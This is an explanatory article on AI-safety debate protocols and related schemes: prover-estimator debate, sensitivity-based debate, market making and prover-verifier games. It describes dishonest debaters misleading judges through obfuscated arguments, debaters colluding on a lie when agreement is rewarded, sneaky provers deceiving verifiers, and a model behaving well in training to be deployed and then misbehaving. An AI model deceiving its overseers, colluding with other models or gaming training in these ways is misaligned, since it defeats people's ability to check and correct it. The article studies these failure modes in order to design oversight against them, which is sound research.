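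Li and colleagues give an example in which a researcher may rely on a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose forty of sixty papers support the assumption. To overturn the conclusion, Bob must reject at least ten of those forty, leaving thirty, which is no longer a majority. He minimises the error per paper by claiming that a random ten of the forty are wrong. Each of the forty then has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to fail. An error of ¼ per subclaim therefore causes an error of 1 in the conclusion, so ρ is at least 4. It is also at most 4, because if each paper's error is at most ε, Bob rejects at most 40ε good papers on average, so he can reject ten or more with probability at most 40ε/10 = 4ε.

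If only 31 of the sixty papers support the assumption, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the conclusion. Bob can say that exactly one of the 31 is wrong without saying which, so ρ is 31.

The same reasoning applies when a conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true (an AND). Bob can say that one random subclaim is false. Each subclaim's probability is then off by only 1/q, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is at least q. The chance that at least one subclaim fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is at most qε, so ρ is exactly q.

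### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the first version of the paper depended on a faulty definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026. The first definition required Bob's conditional probability for each subclaim to be within ε of the truth, whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. The new definition limits only his marginal probability for each subclaim, which is the overall chance he gives it.

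Suppose three sources all support a conclusion, which holds if a majority of them are right. Under the first definition with ε = 10 per cent, Bob's errors have to be nearly independent, so two or more sources fail at most 2.8 per cent of the time. Errors therefore seemed to shrink from one level of the argument to the next. But Bob can instead claim a 15 per cent chance that a random two of the three fail together. Each source still fails only 10 per cent of the time, but the conclusion now fails 15 per cent of the time. Bob's conditional probabilities are far from the truth once the first source has failed, but that happens only one time in ten, so Alice can rarely gain from it. Her average gain depends on the marginal error, which is why the corrected definition uses it.

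Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Brown-Cohen and Lijie Chen later developed a simpler protocol for the same problems.

Before the correction, stability required errors to shrink at every level, which ruled out any argument whose errors accumulate. Errors may now grow by a factor of ρ, and even an AND of q subclaims has a stability value, but a high value makes the debate less efficient.

### Why honesty pays

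Under the corrected protocol, the final round has weight 1, and each earlier round has 1/ρ times the weight of the round after it. With d levels of subclaims, the draw at the start has weight 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

Take an argument with ρ = 4 and one level of subclaims. The initial draw has weight 1/16, the comparison after it 1/4, and the judge's verdict 1. Suppose Alice's answer is correct, but Bob gives it a probability of 20 per cent instead of 100. Alice collects an average of 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.0125 from the draw. Bob then has two main options:

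- He tells the truth about the subclaims. His new estimates make the main claim certain, 80 percentage points above his first estimate, and Alice collects 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2.
- He keeps lying consistently. His subclaims must then make the conclusion fail 80 per cent of the time. Since ρ is 4, he has to be off by at least 20 percentage points on one of them. Alice picks that subclaim, the judge confirms it, and she collects at least 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

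Either way, Alice receives at least 0.2125. If Bob had been honest, she would have received only 1/16, or 0.0625. Because the weights grow, Bob can't gain by waiting to tell the truth.

This is the idea behind the completeness half of the theorem. Let V be Alice's total reward. If the honest argument is provable for all but a share γ of the questions, and stable for all but a share γ, then Alice has an honest strategy for which

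E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on at least a share 1 − 2γ of the questions. This holds whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

For soundness, let A(x) be Alice's answer to a question x, and L(x) the correct answer. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that keeps her average reward over all questions to

E[V] ≤ P(A(x) = L(x))/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by computing more. If Alice answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly, she therefore gets at most 70 per cent of the honest reward, plus η. Soundness doesn't require stability or provability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by using fragile arguments or subclaims that nobody can answer.

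These results mean that Alice can't be wrong very often at equilibrium. In the revised proof, if provability and stability each fail on 1 per cent of the questions and the other margins are small enough, she answers less than 5 per cent incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could also tell from her average reward whether training had succeeded. This works only if Bob is playing close to his best reply, because a badly trained Bob could let a dishonest Alice earn as much reward as an honest one.

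The guarantee holds only on average over the questions used in training. Alice may still win with a false answer to a particular question, and the paper doesn't claim that the judge can always tell who is right.

### What Bob has to compute

The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by repeated correction. He starts by treating every combination of answers to the subclaims as equally likely. The procedure then looks for a calculation that uses Alice's strategy to distinguish his probabilities from the correct answers. For example, subclaims to which Bob gives 60 per cent might turn out to be true 80 per cent of the time when Alice says his estimate is too low. Bob can then consult a copy of Alice and raise his estimate whenever she would say it is too low. The corrections stop when Alice can't detect any error larger than a chosen size. Bob may still be wrong about individual subclaims, but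 Alice can't gain from his errors on average.

Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the correct answers. The proof uses it only to show that a good Bob exists and isn't too large, so training would have to find him by other means. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that the models they trained on this kind of game settled on degenerate strategies instead.

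In the proof, Bob is a circuit of size O(q · 2³ᑫ · n · d²/η²) that may consult Alice at every gate, where n is the length of the question and q is the number of subclaims at each step. This size is exponential in q because Bob needs a probability for each of the 2ᑫ possible combinations of answers. With five levels of subclaims, as in the table, Bob would need about q⁵ debates to catch one flaw if he picked subclaims at random, whereas prover-estimator debate needs about ρ⁵ debates for a useful training signal.

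| How the subclaims support the claim | ρ | ρ⁵ | q⁵ | 2³ᑫ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 must be true | 5 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 32,768 |
| Majority of 5, all true | 5/3 | 13 | 3,125 | 32,768 |
| Majority of 6, four true | 4 | 1,024 | 7,776 | 262,144 |
| Majority of 60, forty true | 4 | 1,024 | 778 million | 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ |

Debate saves a great deal when five sources agree, but nothing when every subclaim must be true. It would save even more in the example with sixty papers, but Bob's circuit would be impossibly large, so Alice would have to group the papers into small sets, and the argument would have to remain stable after the grouping.

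The margin η adds to the computation required because it has to be small compared with the honest reward, which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five levels. If η is 1 per cent of that, the factor 1/η² alone is about 170 billion. Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, only in the sense that it grows polynomially with the length of the question while q stays fixed. A trained model might estimate probabilities with far less computation than the circuit in the proof, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it would.

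### Why Alice has to lead

Bob's construction also explains why the theorem guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium. An honest Alice can commit to her strategy first because it works against any Bob. But the proof uses a particular Alice's strategy to construct Bob's probabilities, which are designed to withstand that one Alice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob for several updates after each update to Alice, so that he is close to his best reply when she learns from the result. They also suggest giving the two debaters different tasks. In most earlier experiments, the debaters differed only in who spoke first. In the pull request example, Alice would write the code and supply tests, and Bob would estimate from the code's structure where bugs are likely. No single test has to be decisive, but together the tests should make it likely that the code works.

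### True arguments that lose

An honest Alice can lose if her argument is too delicate. Suppose she has a correct proof with a hundred steps, all of which must be right, and the developers have set the weights for ρ = 4 with one level of subclaims. Bob claims that the theorem is certainly false and that one step contains a mistake, but says he doesn't know which. He gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being correct. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing until the last round, when the judge confirms the step she chose and she gains 0.01. This is less than the 0.0625 she would have gained against an honest Bob, so Bob does better by lying.

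Setting the weights for ρ = 100 would solve this problem, but then the reward for honesty against an honest Bob would be only 1/10,000. With more levels, the training signal would soon become too weak to use.

Bob's estimates for this correct proof look just like his honest estimates for the ten intervals. The protocol doesn't distinguish a sound argument with many essential steps from an obfuscated one, and gives little reward for either. This is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues mean when they say they need stability for usefulness but not for safety. Failing to reward a correct answer is safer than rewarding a false one, but it can make debate unhelpful for a question both debaters can answer.

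One possible solution is for debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer checks each step, and to use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

Another option is to collect several pieces of evidence for each claim and take a majority vote, as the first version of the paper proposed. If five independent pieces of evidence are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. This requires the evidence to be independent. According to the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a shared blind spot can make all the pieces fail together without changing how often each one fails. The majority is then wrong 10 per cent of the time, and checking the pieces one by one doesn't reveal the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't check independence,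 and that both safety and usefulness depend on independence if developers use voting to make arguments stable.

### Does this solve the original problem?

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on the forum post, but said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called the paper's title, which begins "Avoiding Obfuscation", a bit misleading, but the revised version has the same title.

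Jacob Pfau, who has co-authored other work with Irving, asked Barnes why. He said that even if she had already thought of obfuscation as a threat only to completeness, the result should be news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way, since one can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She said the difficulty in 2020 was telling honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the original examples.

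Barnes saw two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscation may be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in her trials might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she thought exceptions were easy to find, and mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without examples of translated text. Such a model may identify a correct translation without having a short argument for it.

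The second is that a better protocol might detect whether debaters would know where to look for a flaw if an argument contained one. A mathematician who understands a proof can often see quickly whether a lemma is correct, even if the proof is long and every step matters. Nobody can see in a similar way which interval contains a factor of x. Prover-estimator debate doesn't use this difference, so it penalises both arguments for being delicate.

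Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment and added that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. He hoped to see more trials with people and new sets of questions designed to reveal it. He and Brown-Cohen had already written in the post that their result doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

Barnes's objection seems right about the problem she originally posed, but the theorem offers more than a rule that the judge should ignore suspicious arguments. It describes a reward under which obfuscation doesn't benefit a debater on average, even if the judge doesn't recognise it. How useful this is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and Pfau suggested a way to find out. Debaters who have read a textbook's proof of theorem X would argue about whether the proof uses theorem Y, in front of a judge who can't see it.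 A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for such a judgment would look like.

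## Is there a simpler protocol, and what is the limit?

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probability estimates with a random check. In their sensitivity-based debate, Alice answers all her subclaims herself, and Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. He can either show that a few wrong answers would overturn her conclusion, in which case she loses, or pick one subclaim to debate next.

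### How a debate runs

Before the debate starts, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims (such as a majority vote), the number of levels d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive each step may be.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If these answers don't imply her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
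4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice must now defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After d levels, the judge answers the last subclaim. Alice wins if the judge's answer matches hers.

Suppose there are now 99 papers on the statistical assumption from the earlier example, and only 49 are correct and support it. That is one short of a majority, but Alice claims the assumption holds. She has to decide how many papers to lie about.

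If she claims 50 papers, she needs only one lie, and checking one of the 50 at random would find it 2 per cent of the time. But she would lose her majority if any one of the 50 were false, so Bob can reject the argument outright. If she claims 66, her majority looks safe, but 17 of the 66 are lies, and checking one at random finds a lie about a quarter of the time.

| Papers Alice counts as support | Errors that would overturn her majority | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a lie |
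|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers. An honest Alice with 65 genuine papers loses because her sensitivity is 65/16, just over 4. The protocol therefore rejects the same delicate arguments as prover-estimator debate, both the false one about the ten intervals and the correct proof with a hundred essential steps.

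### Fractional block sensitivity

Complexity theorists call the sensitivity in the table fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse her conclusion. Each sensitive block gets a weight from 0 to 1, and the weights of the blocks containing any given subclaim can add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible.

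When Alice claims 50 papers, each paper is a sensitive block by itself, so 50 blocks fit. When she claims 66, a sensitive block needs at least 17 of them, so only three separate blocks fit, with 15 papers left over. Allowing fractional blocks raises the total to 66/17, or about 3.9.

In symbols, each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B, and the sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, which is a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints:

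maximise Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here, the dual gives weights to the subclaims instead of the blocks:

minimise Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights within each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Bob uses this second version to decide what to check. He picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. The 66 papers each have weight 1/17, so he is equally likely to pick any of them.

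This works because the false answers behind a false conclusion always form a sensitive block. If Alice corrected them all, the agreed rule would give the true conclusion, which is the opposite of hers. The false answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1. All the subclaims together weigh at most ρ, or Bob would have rejected the argument. His chance of picking a false answer is thus at least 1/ρ.

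The weights needn't be equal. Suppose a drug counts as effective if one large trial and at least two of four smaller trials are sound, and Alice says all five are. A flaw in the large trial would overturn her conclusion, as would flaws in any three of the smaller ones. Bob gives the large trial a weight of 1 and each smaller trial 1/3, for a total of 7/3. He checks one trial, picking the large one with probability 3/7 and each smaller one with probability 1/7. If the conclusion is false, he finds a false answer at least 43 per cent of the time. If he picked each trial equally often, he would catch a lie about the large trial only 20 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues point out that the robustness condition in Chen and colleagues' single-system method corresponds to the special case of equal weights.

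Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in the July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator debate paper that fractional block sensitivity also equals the protocol's stability value ρ. Suppose Bob may make each subclaim wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. He does the most damage by reversing whole sensitive blocks at random, and the packing limit caps the total probability of this at 10 per cent times the sensitivity.

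The calculation can be difficult. The 99 subclaims can form about 6 × 10²⁹ different sets, so Bob can't list them all. He doesn't have to for a majority vote, because all the supporting papers play the same role. A complicated rule without this symmetry might be practical only with a few subclaims.

### What the checks cost

In a debate with several levels, Bob must pick a false answer at every level. If he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of doing so at each level, his chance over three levels is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. With 99 subclaims per step, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom.

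| | Sensitivity-based debate | Checking the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| General cost | about ρᵈ debates | qᵈ final questions |
| q = 99, ρ = 4, d = 3 | 64 | 970,299 |

Sixty-four debates would catch a lie about 63 per cent of the time, and 293 would catch it 99 per cent. Each debate needs one judgment from the judge and 297 answers from Alice, so 293 debates take up to about 87,000 answers, which is still less than a tenth of the whole tree. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but Li and colleagues note that the debaters would have to work through the entire tree.

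The number of debates grows quickly with depth, and ten levels at ρ = 4 would take about a million. Raising ρ allows more delicate arguments but requires more computation.

If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice wins every debate, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. But if the judge got 1 per cent of the final questions wrong, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 293 debates about 95 per cent of the time.

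### Two improvements on prover-estimator debate

The first improvement is that Bob no longer needs a strategy designed for a particular Alice, because his checking probabilities depend only on the agreed rule and the answers she has just given. Alice wins with certainty if she is correct and can answer the subclaims of an argument within the limit.

Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is slightly too strong for Bob in a single debate, because if he knew that Alice always lied about the first subclaim, he would do better by picking it every time. But he can check at random without knowing where Alice lies, and with enough repetitions this almost always wins, so no other strategy could do much better.

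Bob also no longer needs the enormous circuit from the earlier proof. Even in a vote over sixty papers, he only has to pick one supporting paper at random.

Each debate still provides only a weak training signal. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a dishonest Alice might win 63 debates out of 64, barely worse than an honest Alice's perfect record. Developers would have to run many debates on each question or average over many questions to see the difference.

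The second improvement is that the guarantee holds for every question. Suppose Alice answers 10,000 questions and lies about one, perhaps because a false answer there would do the most damage. The lie would hardly change her average reward in prover-estimator debate. In sensitivity-based debate, running 293 debates about that question would expose the lie with 99 per cent probability. A developer could therefore use the protocol to check one important answer after training, although each check would need new human judgments.

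Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in their July revision that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Three months later, four of the six authors published this protocol, which covers the same problems without one.

### Why no similar protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the cost. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees Alice's whole argument tree, may talk to her freely, and can ask the human-judgment oracle m questions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is another set of human answers that would reverse the main conclusion but change the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker who is right with probability 1 − ε in both situations therefore needs

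m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

For ρ = 4 and three levels, being right 90 per cent of the time takes at least 52 questions.

The 66 papers show why. Suppose they are all sound, and the checker has time to examine one. Now suppose instead that 17 are flawed, and that they are the 17 the checker is least likely to examine. That removes the majority, but the checker notices at most 26 per cent of the time. If each paper's soundness rests on a similar vote, the flaws can again lie where the checker is least likely to look, and the chance of noticing falls to about 7 per cent. A third level reduces it to less than 2 per cent.

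The bound applies to each argument, not only the hardest ones, so Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal. If Alice knows a less sensitive argument for the same claim, she should use that one instead.

The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. Since Bob only predicts what a person would say, much of this work could be computation rather than human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* counts only the bits that the judge reads. By that measure, fewer than thirty bits would be enough for the tree with 970,299 final questions, but Bob would have to find the faulty step himself.

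### Opening the black box

The lower bound assumes that human judgment is a black box, in which one answer reveals nothing about the others, and that all the final questions are different. Real judgments are often related. If twenty papers use the same dataset, one judgment about the dataset may settle all twenty, and someone who rejects a statistical method in one paper will probably reject it in the next. A protocol that used such connections might need fewer than ρᵈ questions.

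Li and colleagues conclude that theorists will have to relax the black-box assumption to make further progress. But they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgment, as a method like Shamir's would require.

More limited assumptions might be enough. If the oracle behaves like a low-degree polynomial and a cheating system has limited computing time, Chen and colleagues' verifier needs to query the oracle only once. They show that a fixed database can be put into this form, which could help with factual look-ups, but not with questions like whether a study has a serious flaw. They see the method as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

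A protocol could also make better use of what Bob knows. He can solve the same problems as Alice, but in sensitivity-based debate he only needs to understand how her argument fits together. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, but they don't have one. Barnes hopes for a similar protocol, one that detects when a debater would know where to look for a flaw.

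### What each protocol needs

The table compares the conditions under which the honest side can win. In every row, the theory assumes that the judge answers the final question reliably, apart from the random variation that doubly-efficient debate allows. The theorems also don't show that training will find the winning strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. It constructs cases in which competing debaters never learn the correct answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

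| Protocol | Limits on the debaters | What the judge must do | Argument required | Equilibrium | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | None; the honest side may need unlimited computation | Run a fast check on the transcript | A debate of polynomial length, enough for any problem in PSPACE | Optimal play in a zero-sum game | Every question |
| Cross-examination with saved copies | None; copies must not communicate | Check one narrow step and compare the copies' answers | May be exponentially long, if copies can answer questions about any part; reaches NEXP | Optimal play in a zero-sum game | Every question |
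| Doubly-efficient debate | Honest side polynomial, dishonest side unlimited | Make a constant number of human judgments, or about K² if judgments vary | Written out in full and checkable by a person; low K if judgments vary | Dominant strategies | Every question, with some chance of error if judgments vary |
| Prover-estimator debate | Similar abilities, with extra computation for Bob | Judge the last claim | Low ρ at every step, and Alice can answer every subclaim | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | Average over questions |
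| Sensitivity-based debate | Honest Alice can answer her subclaims, and Bob can calculate sensitivity; dishonest side unlimited | Judge one claim per debate, over about ρᵈ debates | Low ρ at every step, and Alice can answer every subclaim | Dominant strategies | Every question |

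## What changes with other payoffs, more debaters or no judge?

In every protocol so far, two debaters compete for a verdict. In market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in *AI safety via market making* (2020), only one model argues and there is no winner. A second model predicts what a human will believe after reading all the arguments, and the arguing model is rewarded for changing that prediction.

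### Market making step by step

Hubinger calls the predicting model the market maker and the arguing model the trader. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

1. The market maker states the probability that the human will end up saying yes.
2. The trader sees this prediction and writes an argument.
3. The market maker reads the argument and states a new probability. The trader's reward is the distance between the two probabilities, whichever way the prediction moved.
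4. The trader writes further arguments until the prediction stops changing or the two models reach a fixed limit.
5. The human reads the question and all the arguments and states a final probability, p\*.
6. Each prediction p costs the market maker −p\* log p − (1 − p\*) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals p\*.

After training, the developer discards the trader and asks only the market maker questions. If the training worked, the market maker's first prediction is what the human would conclude after hearing all the trader's arguments.

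Suppose the question is whether to merge a pull request, and the trader makes three arguments.

| Latest argument | Prediction of "yes" | Trader's reward | Market maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | – | 1.47 |
| A function fails on empty input | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Other code checks that the input is never empty | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| This pull request deletes that check | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

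A fourth argument leaves the prediction at 0.10, so the exchange ends. The human reads everything and also says 0.10. Training now pushes the market maker to predict 0.10 before it has read any argument. Once it does, the first three arguments no longer earn the trader any reward.

The trader argued against merging, then for it, then against it again. A trader gains by overturning its own arguments, so one model plays the roles of both Alice and Bob. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge hears one adviser who may defend the wrong answer throughout.

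The names come from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a share costs 50 cents, and someone with $10 to spend can influence the event. If they can raise its probability to 80 per cent, they buy 20 shares, which are then worth $16 on average. If they can lower it to 20 per cent, they make the same profit by betting against it. They therefore want to move the probability as far from the price as possible, in either direction. If the price stays stable while such people are trading, it must already account for anything they could do. In Hubinger's scheme, the event is the human saying yes, and the trader influences it by arguing.

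The trader has to be myopic, maximising the reward for its current argument and ignoring later ones. In the example, it earned 1.5 in total by spreading out what it knew. If it had mentioned the faulty function and the deleted check together, it would have moved the prediction from 0.80 to 0.10 and earned 0.70, which is more than it got for its first argument but less than half of its total. A myopic trader would reveal both facts immediately, while one that plans ahead would hold the second back. Hubinger notes that Katja Grace had a similar idea earlier, which was to pay a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano gave up on it because a liar who plans ahead can earn more by splitting the information into ever smaller pieces.

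### Claimed advantages and the human's final belief

Hubinger thinks market making's need for myopia is an advantage. Debaters need a limited horizon too, because a debater that cared about later debates might behave well in training to get deployed, and then misbehave. But debaters must plan ahead within a debate, so the developers would need to check whether that planning stops when the debate ends. With market making, they would only need to detect whether a model plans ahead at all, which is probably easier. Hubinger suggests that the human could inspect both models with the market maker's help, but he wrote in the comments that whether this would work was still largely unknown.

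He also expects market making to do better on open-ended questions, where the market maker predicts the human's whole written answer. A debate shows the human the two most convincing positions, whereas the trader can bring up any position. This difference matters less if the judge's preferences are consistent. When the question is where to go on holiday, for example, two statements are then enough to find the best destination. But if the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Hawaii and Hawaii to Bali, the difference matters more, because whoever answers second can always win.

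Both schemes aim for what a person would believe after hearing the arguments, and that belief may be false. Hubinger acknowledges that market making could settle on "deceptive equilibria", in which false arguments convince people more than true ones do. He thinks its equilibrium is probably better than debate's, but he doesn't hold this view very strongly. One commenter pointed out that the trader's first argument might persuade the human to ignore all the others, and the prediction would then be stable immediately, whatever the true answer was.

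People may also need far longer to make up their minds than the training allows. Another commenter gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people have thought about for centuries and are still partly confused about. If training always stopped after a fixed number of arguments, the market maker would learn to predict what the person thought at that point. Hubinger would instead continue until the prediction stops changing, but he couldn't say what the market maker would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training.

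### Which questions market making can settle

The simple market-making scheme is weaker than debate in theory, reaching only NP while debate reaches PSPACE. A commenter showed the weakness with an example about adding numbers. Suppose the human has to check the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, ten rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single number. In market making, a trader has no opponent to challenge a false sum, so the human needs to see and check all 1,023 additions.

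Hubinger solves this by letting the trader cite the market maker's own predictions. For example, the trader could say that the market maker predicts 480 for the first half and 520 for the second, so the total must be 1,000. If the market maker is right about both halves but wrong about the total, this argument moves its prediction and earns the trader a reward. A market maker that leaves the trader nothing to exploit must therefore be right about single numbers, then about pairs, and so on up to the whole list, while the human still adds only two numbers at a time.

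With this change, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* puts market making at EXP or higher. EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, includes PSPACE and lies within NEXP, which debate reaches with cross-examination. If the models can also use pointers (short labels for texts too long for the human to read), market making reaches R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program is certain to answer eventually. Market making was at first the only proposal on the list at EXP, but Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), raised several forms of amplification to EXP as well.

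These proofs assume that the models are optimal and that the human considers only arguments of a few permitted forms. A less strict human could fall for circular arguments. For example, the trader could claim that 8 − 5 = 2 because the market maker says that 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because the market maker says that 8 − 5 = 2. In a debate, the judge sees the whole line of argument, so an opponent can point out a circle if it is short enough. In market making, the human could require each claim to rest on a simpler one, but outside arithmetic it is often unclear which of two claims is simpler.

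In the comments on the list of complexity classes, one reader objected that nobody can build the optimal models the proofs describe, since real machines can't solve problems outside P at any useful size. Another replied that it still helps to know what a method would do at its optimum, much as proofs of convergence are a reason to trust a learning algorithm. That seems right, but it only justifies using the list to rule out methods that would fail even with perfect models. It doesn't show that a method higher on the list would work better in practice.

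Training might also never converge. Once the market maker always predicts the human's final answer, the trader earns nothing, which gives it a reason to become unpredictable. In a commenter's example, the human wants to know how many of a large number of coin flips came up heads. The human sees one coin per argument and counts each unseen coin as half a head, so each coin the trader reveals moves the human's estimate up or down by half a head. If the trader reveals a few coins at random, the market maker can't know which ones the human will see, so the trader keeps earning. The market maker then has no reason to report the true number of heads from the start.

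Hubinger replied that the trader he wants would treat the market maker as fixed and ignore how its own habits had shaped the market maker's training. He conceded that ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The theory of two-player zero-sum games doesn't help either, because the trader's gain isn't the market maker's loss.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making without any training. They prompted the same model to play both roles for up to ten rounds, stopping when the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other. They tested 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Accuracy rose from the first answer to the last in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and fell in the other 22. The gains were largest for a mid-sized Qwen model, at 11 to 18 percentage points, while two open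 models from OpenAI each got worse on four of the five sets.

The experiment has little bearing on Hubinger's proposal because the market maker had to judge whether a claim was true, not predict a human's belief, and it was exactly as capable as the trader. The researchers compared the model's final answers only with its first ones and with debate, so some of the gain may have come just from asking the model to think again. They also say that they didn't test what happens when a trader deliberately misleads.

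### Fairer turns, graded scores and more debaters

Irving and colleagues considered smaller changes to the rules in 2018. The first group deals with the order of speaking, which can matter a lot. In the four-pixel version of their digit experiment without commitment, the judge was right 51 per cent of the time when the honest debater moved first and about 68 per cent when it moved second. They suggest three remedies:

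- Both debaters could make each statement at the same time. This treats them equally, but the game may become noisier and harder to learn.
- The debaters could hold two debates on the same question and swap places for the second. The judge then decides who did better overall, but has to read twice as much.
- The judge could give the disadvantaged debater some extra points, as Go players do by adding 6.5 points to the second player's score. This requires judges who give scores rather than just name a winner.

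Scores would also discourage desperate gambles. A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight because it doesn't matter how heavily they lose. Suppose the judge scores each debate from −1 to 1, and Alice would score −0.1 by arguing carefully. If she makes a misleading claim, she has a 30 per cent chance of scoring 0.2 because Bob misses it, but she scores −0.8 if he catches it. If only winning counts, she should make the claim, because she would otherwise lose. If her reward is the score itself, she should argue carefully, because the claim would score −0.5 on average. Gambling can be useful, though, because a debater who is losing may also search for a subtle argument that turns out to be important.

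Another variant brings in a new Alice and a new Bob at every step. The judge decides which member of each pair made the better statement. The seventh Alice has no reason to defend a lie or an honest mistake by the second, because she gets no share of the second Alice's reward. In theory, this may be more powerful than ordinary debate, which is the special case where every Alice gets the same score.

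However, the judge now has to rate individual statements. An amateur can see who won a finished game of Go but often can't tell which moves were mistakes. Games with more than two players are also harder to solve. A computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum games small enough to write out as a table, but nobody knows a method that fast for games with more players. Irving and colleagues also note that the most impressive results in self-play have come from two-player zero-sum games.

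### When both sides can gain

All of these variants keep the debaters in competition. Irving and colleagues warned that debaters who earn more by agreeing may agree on a lie. Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1 and the loser 0, while an undisputed answer gives each debater 0.5. If Alice lies, Bob gains 0.5 by exposing her. Now suppose the developers notice that debaters who agree are usually right, so they add a bonus of 0.6 each for agreement. Bob then gets 1.1 for staying silent and only 1 for exposing the lie. He no longer has a reason to look for flaws, so the judge hears no objection.

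If the bonus is less than 0.5, Bob still has some reason to object, at least when he is sure of winning. If he thinks he has only a 70 per cent chance of convincing the judge, a bonus of 0.3 is enough to keep him quiet. Competition also has drawbacks, since Lechner and colleagues found cases in which only cooperating debaters learn the correct answers. But any reward for cooperation has to come with some other way to catch a shared lie.

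Prover-verifier games keep part of debate's conflict and also train the judge. A prover tries to persuade a verifier, usually a weaker model. The verifier earns reward for reaching the correct answer, and the prover earns reward when the verifier accepts the answer the prover is defending, right or wrong. Both can gain if that answer is correct, but if it is wrong, the prover can gain only by misleading the verifier. Unlike the fixed judge in the digit experiment, the verifier can learn during training from tricks that have fooled it.

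Under the simpler rule of rewarding the prover whenever the verifier is right, the prover could just send "yes" or "no", and the verifier could learn to believe it. Both would get perfect scores in training without the prover proving anything, and the verifier would have no defence against a prover that lies. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI therefore included attempts to deceive when they trained models on school mathematics in 2024. Their prover earned reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in a helpful role and incorrect solutions in a sneaky role.

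Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) puts such games, with one prover or several, into a common framework. The name refers to interactive proofs in complexity theory, but there a mathematician designs the verifier's questions, while a neural verifier has to learn what to ask.

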